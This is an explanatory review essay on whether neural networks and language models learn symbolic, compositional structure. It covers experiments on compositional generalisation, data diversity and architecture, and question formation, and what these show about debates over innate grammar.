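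For sentences with varied structures, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", roles based on each word's position from both ends of the sentence fitted the vector at the full stop much better than roles based on its position in the syntax tree. This vector seems to record mainly word order. But in the rewriting tasks, grammatical roles fitted GPT-OSS best, and edits that respected word order but not sentence structure mostly failed. One explanation is that the model represents syntax where a task requires it and doesn't store a whole tree at the end of each sentence.

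The decoder reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences without a mistake from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors at the same full stops. It reconstructed 96% from the formula's vectors, although it had never been trained on them. McCoy and colleagues take this as support for limitivism. In their view, the model's vectors have a symbolic structure with noise in it, the decoder learned to rely on the structure, and the formula's vectors have that structure without the noise.

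This interpretation is reasonable, but the formula has an advantage because it computes its vector from the sentence itself, so it can restore a word that the model's vector had lost. The model's vector also has other uses, such as helping to predict the next sentence, and the information for those uses would be noise to a decoder meant to recover only the words. An implementationalist could therefore say that the symbols are exact but share the vector with other information. Similarly, some of the roughly 10% of edits that failed may have done so because the roles the researchers used were slightly wrong, rather than because the network's symbols were imprecise.

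### Structured vectors, unsystematic behaviour

A network that combines roles and fillers systematically should handle new combinations well. Small networks have a long record of failing at this. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump around left twice", each with the correct sequence of actions. When they trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best got 99.8% of the rest right. When they trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need more, the best got 20.8% right. The networks also failed badly on commands such as "jump twice" when the training data included "jump" only on its own, even though it included "walk twice" and "run twice".

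In COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. A noun such as "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), transformers originally scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on new combinations.

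McCoy and colleagues suggest how such failures could occur in a network with compositional vectors. Their example is word2vec, an early program that learned a vector for each word, with "king" minus "man" plus "woman" coming out close to "queen". But word2vec is only a lookup table, so if "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place. In the same way, a network might develop systematic vectors only for the combinations in its training data. The test with withheld pairs is compatible with this, because the researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula, and the network had been trained on all of them.

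Another possible reason is interference. The role vectors [1, 1] and [1, −1] are at right angles, which makes the words easy to recover. If the vector for the object were [1, 0.9] instead, the two columns of the grid would be nearly equal. The object would be ten times the difference between them, so an error of 0.1 in one column would become an error of 1 in the object. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports that the amount of interference between encodings predicts which new SCAN commands a model gets wrong.

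The old failures also depended on what the training set contained. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) studied one of the hardest tests in COGS, where phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. They added other kinds of noun phrase to the training sentences, but never the combination used in the test.

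| Added to the training sentences, step by step | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7% |
| Phrases such as "a dog eating a bone" | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The 1.7% comes from a training set that Moisio and colleagues had already enlarged by 60% with more sentences of the old kinds, so size alone did not help. Adding verb tenses made little difference either, as expected, because it does not make the noun phrases more varied. Apparently a transformer needs training examples with several kinds of noun phrase in the same places before it treats them as interchangeable. A symbolic learner would also need some evidence that "the cake on the plate" belongs to the same category as "the cake". The gradual improvement looks less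 symbolic, because a program that had acquired the category would apply it every time.

### Practice at combining

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to directly train the skill of combining. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, gives a transformer a long series of small puzzles, each with its own randomly generated language. Each puzzle contains study examples, which pair invented words with coloured symbols, and a new phrase to translate. Unlike in ordinary training, word meanings change between puzzles, so the network can't store them in its weights and has to work them out from the examples.

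Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a puzzle of this kind with 14 study examples, and they answered 80.7% of the new phrases correctly. The transformer answered 82.4% correctly when its answers were sampled according to their probabilities, and the best of ten training runs was perfect when it always gave its most probable answer. A variant of the method had error rates below 1% on the SCAN and COGS tests that involve new words. The transformer also made some of the same kinds of error as people, such as translating every word into exactly one symbol. Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such errors in the training answers, at about the rate at which people made them, so this similarity is less impressive than it sounds.

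*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar effect on a task with colours and animals, where networks trained on many related tasks could handle pairs absent from their study examples. Lake and Baroni presented their result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They trained the same kind of transformer and reached 95.2% on Lake and Baroni's 200 validation puzzles, but 178 of these used combinations of rule types that had already occurred in training, with new words. To test composition itself, they used study examples with two invented words, one that reverses the order of what it joins and one that keeps it. They then asked for phrases in which the order-keeping word came between two uses of the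 reversing word. In one version of the test, the network got none of these right. But when asked for the inner part and the outer step separately, with the same study examples, it got both right 98.8% of the time. Most of its wrong answers on the full phrases were what it would have given if all three words had been the reversing word.

The phrases were no longer than those in training, and both rules were of familiar types. If the network had been running a symbolic program for the puzzle's language, it should have been able to do the whole once it could do each part. This is strong evidence against the implementational reading of these particular networks. They are small and were trained only on such puzzles, so the result alone provides little evidence about large language models. Willkomm and colleagues also note that nobody has yet tested people on the same phrases.

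### Symbols as tools, and symbols as one mode among several

In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen argues that manipulating symbols is a skill people acquire with effort, mostly by working with external symbols such as equations on paper. With practice they internalise part of the skill, but only approximately. In his first study as a doctoral student, he taught people basic group theory, a branch of algebra, through worked examples, and they performed near chance on questions about the formal rules. Professional mathematicians also make mistakes in proofs, which he thinks would be surprising if human reasoning rested on a built-in symbol system.

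Lampinen traces this view to connectionist books of the 1980s. It is the best current case for something close to eliminativism, and it explains why written steps help people and language models so much, which neither of the other readings directly predicts. The argument from errors is weaker, because a mind with exact rules and a poor memory would make errors too. Lampinen's evidence is also behavioural, whereas McCoy and colleagues edited the vectors inside a model and changed its answers as a symbolic description predicts. He could reply that GPT-OSS had internalised an approximate symbol system from its training. That would bring him close to limitivism about the finished network, though he would still deny that the symbols make it intelligent.

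Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* that a good model of language has to handle both strict rules and less clear-cut cases. For example, "a student are crossing the street" is wrong, but "a group of students" can take either "is" or "are", and it is unclear whether "frightened" in "the frightened child" is a verb form or an adjective. She argues that neural networks can handle both kinds of case because of the functions inside their units. One such function, the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Raising its input from 0 to 1 raises its output from 0.5 to 0.73, but raising the input from 5 to 6 raises the output only from 0.993 to 0.998. A unit can therefore respond gradually or almost like an on/off switch, depending on the weights it learns in training.

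Boleda collects evidence that language models use both modes. In one translation system, changing a single unit turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" from *las partes interesadas* into *los partidos interesados*, which is masculine and refers to political parties. In Gemma 2B, the same circuit handles subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. However, about 90% of the attention heads in a small version of GPT-2 respond to several unrelated things.

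Boleda's criterion for "near-symbolic" is that a small part of the network has a causal role in one linguistic construct. She admits that this definition is fuzzy, and it differs from McCoy and colleagues' criterion. Their edits to GPT-OSS changed every number in a vector, so the structure they found is spread out and would not meet Boleda's criterion. Conversely, a unit that switches gender may be discrete without combining with anything. Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about combination, so the tensor product results bear on their argument more directly than dedicated units do. Boleda's strongest point is about the parts of language that have no clean rules, which an exactly symbolic network would presumably handle worse.

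### Evidence that would separate the readings

Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbols describe the problem a mind has to solve, and networks describe the process that approximates a solution. The rules of arithmetic, for example, determine what 7 × 8 is but not how anyone works it out. Griffiths and colleagues expect networks to fall between implementing symbols and making them unnecessary, and they call for more diagnostic tests. Several are possible with existing methods.

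Limitivism predicts that departures from symbolic structure shrink as a network approaches the limit. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the limit is one of training, size, numerical precision or something else, which makes the claim hard to refute. One could fit the formula to a family of models of increasing size, or to one model at several stages of training, and see whether edits succeed more often and whether the gap between 71% and 96% closes. If the gap stayed the same as the models grew, limitivism would lose much of its appeal.

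It also matters whether the departures are useful. A simple symbolic program could perfectly solve every task that McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS. Researchers could try the same replacement on sentences like Boleda's, where the choice between "is" and "are" depends partly on meaning. If GPT-OSS did as well or better with the formula's cleaner vectors, the departures would look like noise that an implementationalist could dismiss. If it did clearly worse no matter how researchers chose the roles, the symbolic description would be leaving out part of what makes the model good at language.

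Tests of new combinations should examine both the network's vectors and its behaviour. A researcher could train a network on text in which "hedgehog" is never a grammatical object, then test it on sentences in which "hedgehog" is one. If the vectors fitted the formula but the answers were wrong, the problem would be in how later layers use the structure. If the vectors did not fit, McCoy and colleagues' comparison with word2vec would be right, and the network's systematic structure would cover only the kinds of combinations in its training text.

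Willkomm and colleagues set the most demanding standard in their ranking of kinds of evidence. Accuracy on a benchmark is the weakest, and performance under controlled changes of structure is stronger. The strongest would be to recover an explicit grammar from a network's internal computations and show that it accounts for the network's answers. The grammar would also have to predict the network's mistakes, including those on phrases where their transformer got both parts right but the whole wrong. Nobody has yet recovered such a grammar for a whole language, even an invented language with a handful of words.

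## Whether architecture or data produces the structure

Engineers choose a network's architecture, training data and objective, and these choices affect everything it learns. A structure counts as learned if the starting weights did not contain it, but this does not show which of the choices mattered. The choices act together, so researchers cannot assign each one a share of the structure, just as they could not divide a rectangle's area between its width and its length. They can, however, test the effect of changing one choice by training many small networks that differ only in that choice and seeing which of them acquire the structure.

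The results bear on the origin claim. If very different architectures acquire the same structure from the same data, a learner doesn't need the features that distinguish them to acquire it. If only one architecture acquires it, a nativist can attribute the structure to whatever that architecture has and the others lack.

### Four ways to make the data more varied

Li and Webb ran an experiment of this kind with the small transformers described earlier, which learned the patterns ABA and ABB. For the five tokens "ga ti ga wo fe", for example, the correct answer is "wo".

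A network could answer correctly using many separate rules about particular tokens, so the researchers tested whether it represents the pattern itself. The third token reveals the pattern. They averaged the network's vectors at this token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts that used the same tokens. The difference between the two averages should therefore reflect only the pattern. They then took a new ABA prompt and edited the vector at its third token in every layer:

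new vector = old vector − ABA average + ABB average

The network still receives "ga ti ga wo fe", but if it now answers "fe", the edit has switched it to the other rule. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts on which the edit switches the rule. A high flip rate means the network uses a representation of the pattern that doesn't depend on the specific tokens.

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways:

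| What they varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | Most varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens that always have the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

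The first row is the least surprising, because networks with very few examples also failed on new prompts. The second row is more informative, because its networks were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind but had a flip rate close to zero. If "ga" only ever appears as an A and "ti" only as a B, a network can recognise the pattern from the third token alone, without comparing tokens. When the test reversed the roles, so that "ga" appeared as a B, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed. Networks with a much larger vocabulary passed, presumably because comparing two tokens is easier than memorising the roles of thousands.

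The last row is harder to interpret because the rules differed in length as well as number. The ten rules were five-token patterns such as ABCBA, while the two rules were the usual three-token patterns.

Less varied data sometimes only delayed the symbolic solution. With 50 or 100 tokens, the networks first became accurate without it, but their flip rate rose sharply when training continued for much longer. The delay depended on the size of the network. With 50 tokens, a network with 86 million parameters had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, while one with about half a million parameters already had a flip rate of 96%. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. Network size is part of architecture, and here it made as much difference as any change to the data, although Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture,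 is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

### Removing attention

Transformers have several built-in features that look useful for handling symbols, such as shared weights and attention based on content. Li and Webb changed these features one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens:

- **No shared feedforward weights.** Each position in the input got its own feedforward weights, so what the network learned at one position no longer applied at the others. The flip rate was 100%.
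- **One vector for query, key and value.** Separate vectors let a token search for one thing while offering another. Without them, the flip rate was still 100%.
- **A different way of scoring.** A small network computed the attention scores, instead of the usual multiplication of query and key, which is well suited to detecting that two things are the same. The flip rate was about 90%, with more variation between runs.
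- **No attention at all.** A plain feedforward network received all five tokens at once as one long vector. It reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to become accurate, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

A plain network also reached 100% on the task of linking entities to attributes. This is good evidence that a learner doesn't need attention to acquire an abstract rule. In both the plain network and the transformer, the flip rate fell as more tokens had fixed roles.

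However, all these networks kept discrete tokens and a shared embedding table, so "ga" started with the same embedding in the first position as in the third, which made the match easier to detect. The plain network also used this table to produce its answer. Marcus's network for copying binary numbers had no such table and could not transfer what it learned from one digit to another. The experiment doesn't show whether the plain network would have succeeded without the table.

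The task was also easy for a plain network because the input always had five tokens, so the network could use fixed weights to compare the third token with the first and second. In ordinary text, the words to compare can be almost any distance apart. The edit was also less precise in the plain network. In the transformer it changed only the vector at the third token, but the plain network has no separate vector for each token, so the edit changed its whole internal state. Some of the flips may have come from pushing the network directly towards an answer.

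Llama has two kinds of attention head for this task that Li and Webb's transformers lack. The researchers suspect that producing these heads takes more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they haven't tested this.

### Word-like data and learning from examples

An earlier experiment found that architecture and data both mattered. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked why language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input. They suspected that the distribution of words in text was responsible, and tested this with pictures, whose distribution they could control.

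The experiments used Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. A training sequence showed eight drawings, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth drawing for the network to label. In the basic version, each character kept the same label throughout training. If the ninth character had also appeared among the first eight, the network could either remember its label from earlier training or copy it from the sequence.

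To see which method a network had learned, the researchers tested it on two characters it had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Remembering is no help here, and guessing gives 50%. Several properties of the training data made transformers better at this test:

- **Clustering.** In some training sequences, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times. Words cluster in a similar way, since a name that occurs once in an article is likely to occur again. The more of these sequences there were, the better the transformers did.
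- **Many rare items.** Performance improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and improved again with 12,800, which the researchers obtained by rotating and flipping the drawings.
- **Changing meanings.** It also helped if a character could have different labels in different sequences, as a word can have several meanings.
- **Variation within an item.** Using 20 different drawings of each character worked better than repeating one drawing, even though it made the characters harder to recognise.

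All these changes make memorising less useful or more difficult. As transformers got better at learning from the sequence, they usually got worse at remembering labels. Language models can do both, and Chan and colleagues found that transformers could too if some characters were much more common than others. They made the frequency of a character depend on its rank *x*, with 1 for the most common:

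frequency ∝ 1 / *x*^α

With α = 0, all characters are equally common. With α = 1, the second most common character appears half as often as the first, and the tenth appears a tenth as often. The transformers did well on both tests at about α = 1, which is roughly the value for words in natural languages. They remembered the labels of the common characters, while training on the many rare ones continued to favor learning from the sequence.

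Recurrent networks with the same number of layers and parameters never did better than chance on the new characters under any settings the researchers tried, which suggested that learning from examples requires a transformer. In *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023), Ivan Lee, Nan Jiang and Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick tested 13 architectures on other tasks and found that all of them, including recurrent networks, could learn from examples in the input. The architecture may therefore affect how easily a network acquires this ability more than whether it can.

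Data can also determine which mechanism a transformer uses. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes a theoretical result by Kawata and colleagues about induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token by its content. If the earlier copy is always six places back, for example, a network can learn to look six places back without checking which token is there. Kawata and colleagues showed that the learned mechanism changes sharply from such positional shortcuts to induction heads as the training data becomes more varied.

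### Forming questions by structure or by position

Researchers have run the longest series of experiments of this kind on English questions. The question form of "My walrus does move" is "Does my walrus move?" There are at least two rules that give this result. One moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They differ for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move":

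- **Main auxiliary:** "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"
- **First auxiliary:** "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

Only the first rule depends on sentence structure. Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the rules but still learn the correct one, so they must have an innate preference for rules based on structure.

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on questions that fit both rules and then tested them on questions that fit only one. In a second task, the networks changed sentences from the past tense to the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would write "swim". The table gives the percentage of test sentences for which a typical network chose the right auxiliary or verb form.

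| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 1% | 4% |
| Recurrent network, with brackets in the text to mark the tree | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped network, with the correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-shaped network, with the same simple branching for every sentence | 5% | 7% |

The tree-shaped network combines the vectors of neighbouring words into phrase vectors, then combines those until it has one vector for the sentence. It reverses this process to produce its output. When the training data clearly supported the first-auxiliary rule, the network learned that rule perfectly. Its design therefore gave it an inductive bias towards structure but did not force it to follow the correct rule, and it had this bias only if it received the correct trees.

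Some other recurrent networks preferred the main auxiliary in questions, but all of them relied on the nearest noun in the tense task. Across runs, one kind of network chose the main auxiliary from 17% to 90% of the time, depending on its starting weights and the order of its training examples. McCoy, Frank and Linzen concluded that human-like generalisation may need syntactic structure in the architecture. Later experiments got networks to learn the correct rule in other ways.

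Transformers had also done badly in early tests, scoring below 20%. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that researchers had stopped training too early, when the networks were accurate on familiar kinds of sentence. Average accuracy on the test questions kept rising long after that point, from under 40% to almost 90%. Of the networks with 2 to 10 layers, those of medium depth usually succeeded, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did.

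The first experiments trained networks only to produce the question, whereas a language model also has to predict the words of the original statement. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives and found that only language modelling did well on every task. On English questions it averaged about 75%, with some runs reaching 100%, while the best average for any other objective was 60%. A recurrent network also learned the correct rule when trained as a language model, but not when trained only to produce the question. So part of the apparent difference between architectures came from the objective.

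Ahuja and colleagues explain this by simplicity. "Move the first auxiliary" is a simpler rule than one that depends on clauses, but a language model has to predict every word, and a grammar with phrases can describe whole sentences more simply than a list of rules about neighbouring words. They compared grammars of both kinds and found that transformers preferred the clause-based rule when the grammar with phrases gave the better overall account of the data. Transformers failed to learn that rule in a case where the grammar with phrases did not give the better account.

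They also found both rules inside the same network. Partway through training, one transformer answered 30% of the test questions correctly. Removing one set of attention heads raised this to 100%, while removing a different set lowered it to 0%. They could usually find both sets of heads left by these removals until the end of training, even as the whole network came to follow the correct rule. When they added training questions that fit only the correct rule, they could no longer find heads that followed the other rule.

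**Different data.** The training set also contains statements that the network only has to copy. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, removed those in which a clause interrupts the main clause, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". All 50 of their transformers failed to learn the correct rule for forming questions. When all the copied statements had an interrupting clause, most of the transformers learned the rule. Such statements don't show how to form a question, but a network has to keep track of "unicorn" through the clause in between to predict "does" correctly.

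When Qin and colleagues mixed both kinds of statement, some networks switched back and forth between the rules during training. Those that settled scored either 100% or 0%. The random starting weights could therefore determine which rule a network learned, even when the architecture, data and objective were the same. The interrupted statements were not enough by themselves, since the 2020 training set included them and the recurrent networks trained on it still failed.

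A network can also acquire the preference from earlier training. Mueller, Frank and colleagues found in *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) that models pretrained on large amounts of text preferred the structural rule, and that the architecture alone did not produce this preference. Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found in *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) that starting with simple language, of the kind adults use with children, helps a model acquire it.

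Architecture can still make a large difference. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave transformers a stack, a form of memory in which the last item stored is the first one retrieved. A network can use the stack to set aside the unfinished main clause, process the clause inside it, and then return to the main clause. The best network produced the whole question correctly 32% of the time, while earlier networks without parse trees had typically scored 0% on this stricter test. It received no parse trees either, and learned what to put on the stack during training. But it still preferred the nearest noun in the tense task, so a stack doesn't guarantee a general preference for structure.

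All these experiments used artificial sentences with a small vocabulary. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 10 to 100 million words of more natural text, mostly transcribed speech and simple writing. They then tested whether the transformers gave a correct question a higher probability than an incorrect one. The transformers did so 52–56% of the time, barely better than chance, and more text of this kind did not help. GPT-2, which has the same architecture as the larger of these models but learned from far more text, scored 79%. GPT-5.4 scored over 90%.

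The researchers also tried three built-in biases on the smallest amount of text: training the network on nested brackets first, guiding its attention with parse trees, and limiting its memory early in training. These improved its grammar in general but did not reliably help with questions and the other difficult constructions. Guidance from parse trees had looked essential in 2020, so this result is a reason not to rely on one artificial task. The researchers tried only three biases, so others might still work.

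The question experiments show that a network can prefer a rule based on structure without having trees in its architecture. They give less support to the idea that only data matters, because the same training set led to different rules depending on the objective, the depth of the network, the length of training and chance.

### Absorbing structure that people put into the data

Even if varied data can produce symbolic structure in many architectures, the structure may come from whoever produced the data. Griffiths and colleagues point out that neural networks show human-like symbolic abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems, and that symbolic programs may also check a language model's answers in later training. Networks trained on first-person video do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

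A nativist could accept every result in this section and say that the networks absorbed structure that human brains had supplied. Even so, the networks did more than copy it, because the data usually doesn't show it. For example, English text doesn't include syntax trees, and a list of Othello moves doesn't include a board. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, using sequences that a program generated from trees. Ordinary transformers trained only on the sequences learned to approximate the exact method for inferring the tree from a sequence. They learned relationships between nearby tokens first, then between more distant ones, which correspond to higher levels of the tree.

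Training on something other than language is an obvious test of the argument, but most such experiments still use a symbolic source. Othello-GPT learned from random games that a program generated by applying exact rules to discrete pieces. The tokens in Li and Webb's experiment were meaningless but followed the patterns ABA and ABB. Chan and colleagues used pictures of written characters with discrete labels. These experiments show that a network can acquire symbolic structure without human language, but not that it can do so without a symbolic source.

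The networks that predicted orbits are a better test, because positions in space are continuous and nobody designed the laws of motion. When their training went well, these networks encoded the dimensions of an ellipse or the force on a planet. These quantities are not discrete elements that combine in a hierarchy. This fits the view that training tends to find the structure of whatever produced the data, whether or not that structure is symbolic.

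The failure of the video networks is weaker evidence that a symbolic source is necessary. Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained on as much input as a child receives, including some trained on language, also lack strong symbolic abilities. The amount of data could therefore explain both failures. Separating the two explanations would require a network trained on a very large amount of video, with no text or labels.

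For the origin claim, it doesn't matter much who put the structure into the data. A general learner that absorbs symbolic structure from examples has learned it, just as a person can learn algebra from a textbook someone else wrote. Whether a network could invent symbols in a world without them is a separate question that these experiments don't answer.

### The dispute over grid cells

Researchers can also put structure into a network by accident. The best-known dispute about this concerns grid cells, which are brain cells that fire when an animal is at any of the evenly spaced points that form a triangular grid across the floor. In 2018, two research groups reported that networks developed similar units when trained to track their position from their own movements. This suggested that learning to navigate was enough to produce grid cells.

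Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained thousands of networks with different designs. Almost all learned to track their position, but very few developed grid-like units. The way the researchers represented the correct position during training was crucial. Networks that had to report their position as ordinary coordinates did not develop grids. Grids appeared when networks had to predict the activity of simulated place cells that each responded to one location, were suppressed in a ring around it, and had a response of the right width. In their view, the researchers' choices had produced the grids, rather than the task of navigation.

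Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that the grids appear exactly where their earlier theory predicts. The theory treats a network's units as patterns that add up to the activity of the place cells. A ring of suppression favours patterns with one particular spacing, and if the units cannot have negative activity, the best patterns are triangular grids. On this view the grids are not fragile, because the theory specifies the conditions under which they appear. Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and Sanmi Koyejo answered in 2023 that these conditions are unrelated to tracking position and that the theory's predictions often fail.

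The reply is a good defence of the theory, but even on its account, learning to track position doesn't produce grids by itself. A finding that a structure "emerges" is therefore weak evidence about its cause until researchers have varied the choices they made in setting up the experiment. One such test supports the Othello-GPT result, since seven language models with different designs also learned the board's layout. The role representations in Li and Webb's networks remained when attention was removed, but nobody has yet tried removing the shared embedding table.

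## What machines show about human innateness

A language model starts with random weights and ends up with some representation of subjects, clauses and roles. Many people conclude that children could also start without any innate grammar. This conclusion depends on three premises about the network:

- Before training, it has no bias that is specific to language.
- After training, it represents the language as a human speaker does, and doesn't merely produce similar sentences.
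- It has no advantage over a child, such as far more text, that could make up for missing innate knowledge.

If all three are true, it is possible to learn a language without innate knowledge of language. Concluding that children learn it that way requires a further premise.

### What a possibility proof requires

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, call a successful network a proof of concept that some learner can acquire some knowledge from some data. They point out that learnable knowledge may still be innate, because an individual born with crucial knowledge has an advantage over one who has to learn it.

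They recommend experiments that take something away from the learner. For example, do learners need to hear sentences with three nested clauses, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", to know that "live" would be wrong at the end? To find out, a researcher could delete all such sentences from a network's training text and then test the network on them. If it chose "lives", it would have learned the rule from simpler sentences.

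This result would apply to children only if the network had no other advantage over them. Its disadvantages would not matter, because a child who hears intonation, sees what people are talking about and gets answers should be able to learn at least as much as a network that has only text. But if the network failed, the lack of this help might be the reason. Warstadt and Bowman therefore think that successes are more informative than failures, and that such experiments are better suited to refuting nativist claims than to supporting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that extra information can make a child's task harder, because the child must work out which parts matter.

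The premise about what the network represents is also hard to establish. Nativist arguments concern what speakers know about their language, and two systems can produce the same sentences from different knowledge. The edits to BERT's clause boundaries are some evidence that networks use the right kind of structure, but they covered only a small part of grammar. The philosopher Gabe Dupre doubts that what networks represent will closely match what speakers know. A text reflects its writer's beliefs, aims and limited memory as well as grammar, so the most compact description of the text may not contain a separate grammar.

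### Chomsky's argument, with "wanna" as the example

Children settle on the same grammar even though what they hear is compatible with many. Chomsky concluded from this that they are born with constraints specific to language, known as Universal Grammar. His argument is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. In *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022) write that in its typical case, learners systematically make inductive leaps that the evidence does not warrant.

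One such case is the contraction of "want to". "Who do you want to kiss?" can become "Who do you wanna kiss?" But "Who do you want to laugh?", which asks who should do the laughing, cannot become "Who do you wanna laugh?" The argument goes as follows:

- At least two rules fit what children hear. One allows "wanna" wherever "want to" occurs. The other forbids it when the question word is the subject of the second verb, as "who" is the subject of "laugh".
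- Nobody tells children that "Who do you wanna laugh?" is wrong, and not hearing it could just mean that it is rare.
- Children learn the stricter rule anyway. One study found adult-like judgements at the age of 3 years and 11 months, though some children continue to make the mistake when they speak.
- Something in the child must therefore favour the stricter rule.
- That something is innate and specific to language.

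The last step is the most controversial. A general learner might learn something relevant from the absence of "wanna" where it would be expected, or from other kinds of question. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to assess what the evidence warrants. Researchers used to rely on intuition for this, and they can now test their intuitions with a network.

### Piantadosi's refutation and the replies

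In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Steven Piantadosi argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that language models make so few grammatical errors that they discredit traditional linguistic theories. He says that language models are our best theory of language if we judge theories by their predictions, and that they have neither a separate module for syntax nor an innate grammar.

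Piantadosi also changes what a theory of learning has to explain. He denies that children learn the strict rules linguists describe, and prefers a graded account in which grammar and meaning mix. This makes language look easier to learn, but he then needs another explanation for the facts that led linguists to propose those rules, such as why "Who do you wanna laugh?" sounds wrong.

An accurate model can still be wrong about how a system works. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt cite astronomical models that put the Earth at the centre and still predicted the planets' motions to several significant figures. They still think language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language, because a model can capture a system's patterns without revealing its mechanism. This is a reasonable defence of using language models to study language.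 It supports Piantadosi's case against innateness less, because that case depends on what children start with and how they learn.

The linguist Roni Katzir, who wrote one of the critical replies to Piantadosi, had also worked with Lan and Chemla to find rare constructions on which language models fail. For example, "Which article did you file without reading?" is acceptable English, but "Which article did you file the report without reading?" is not. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports scores on such pairs for two networks trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children. The transformer preferred the acceptable sentence in 31% of pairs and the recurrent network in 49%, when guessing would give 50%. Larger language models of the time also had trouble with these sentences. If newer models get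 them right, that will show the construction is learnable, but from far more text than any child hears.

Critics also dispute Piantadosi's description of these networks as relatively unconstrained. Every learner has an inductive bias, so the disagreement is about what kind of bias language requires. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer commentaries on an earlier article of theirs and defend a middle position. They argue that the success of language models counts against the idea that innate biases have to be narrowly linguistic and absolute, but not against innate biases in general. They also write that the models do not replace linguistic theory.

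Enough evidence can overcome a soft bias but not an absolute one. Suppose a learner initially considers a structural rule 100 times as likely as a rival, and then hears sentences that are each twice as likely under the rival. After seven sentences, the evidence favours the rival by 2⁷ = 128 to 1, which outweighs the initial preference. A learner with an absolute constraint would give the rival a probability of zero, and no number of sentences would change that. Two commentators, Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz, object that every learner also has absolute limits, because it can only consider hypotheses it can represent. Futrell and Mahowald agree, but say that preferences within those limits explain more about what large networks learn.

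Researchers can treat language models as model systems, studying them for clues about a different system. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes, but a dolphin scientist could still learn a lot from sharks about what catching prey requires. Similarly, studying a language model can suggest a bias to look for in children, but only research on children can show whether they have it. Soft biases may also be enough only for a learner with far more data than children have.

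### What children hear and what models read

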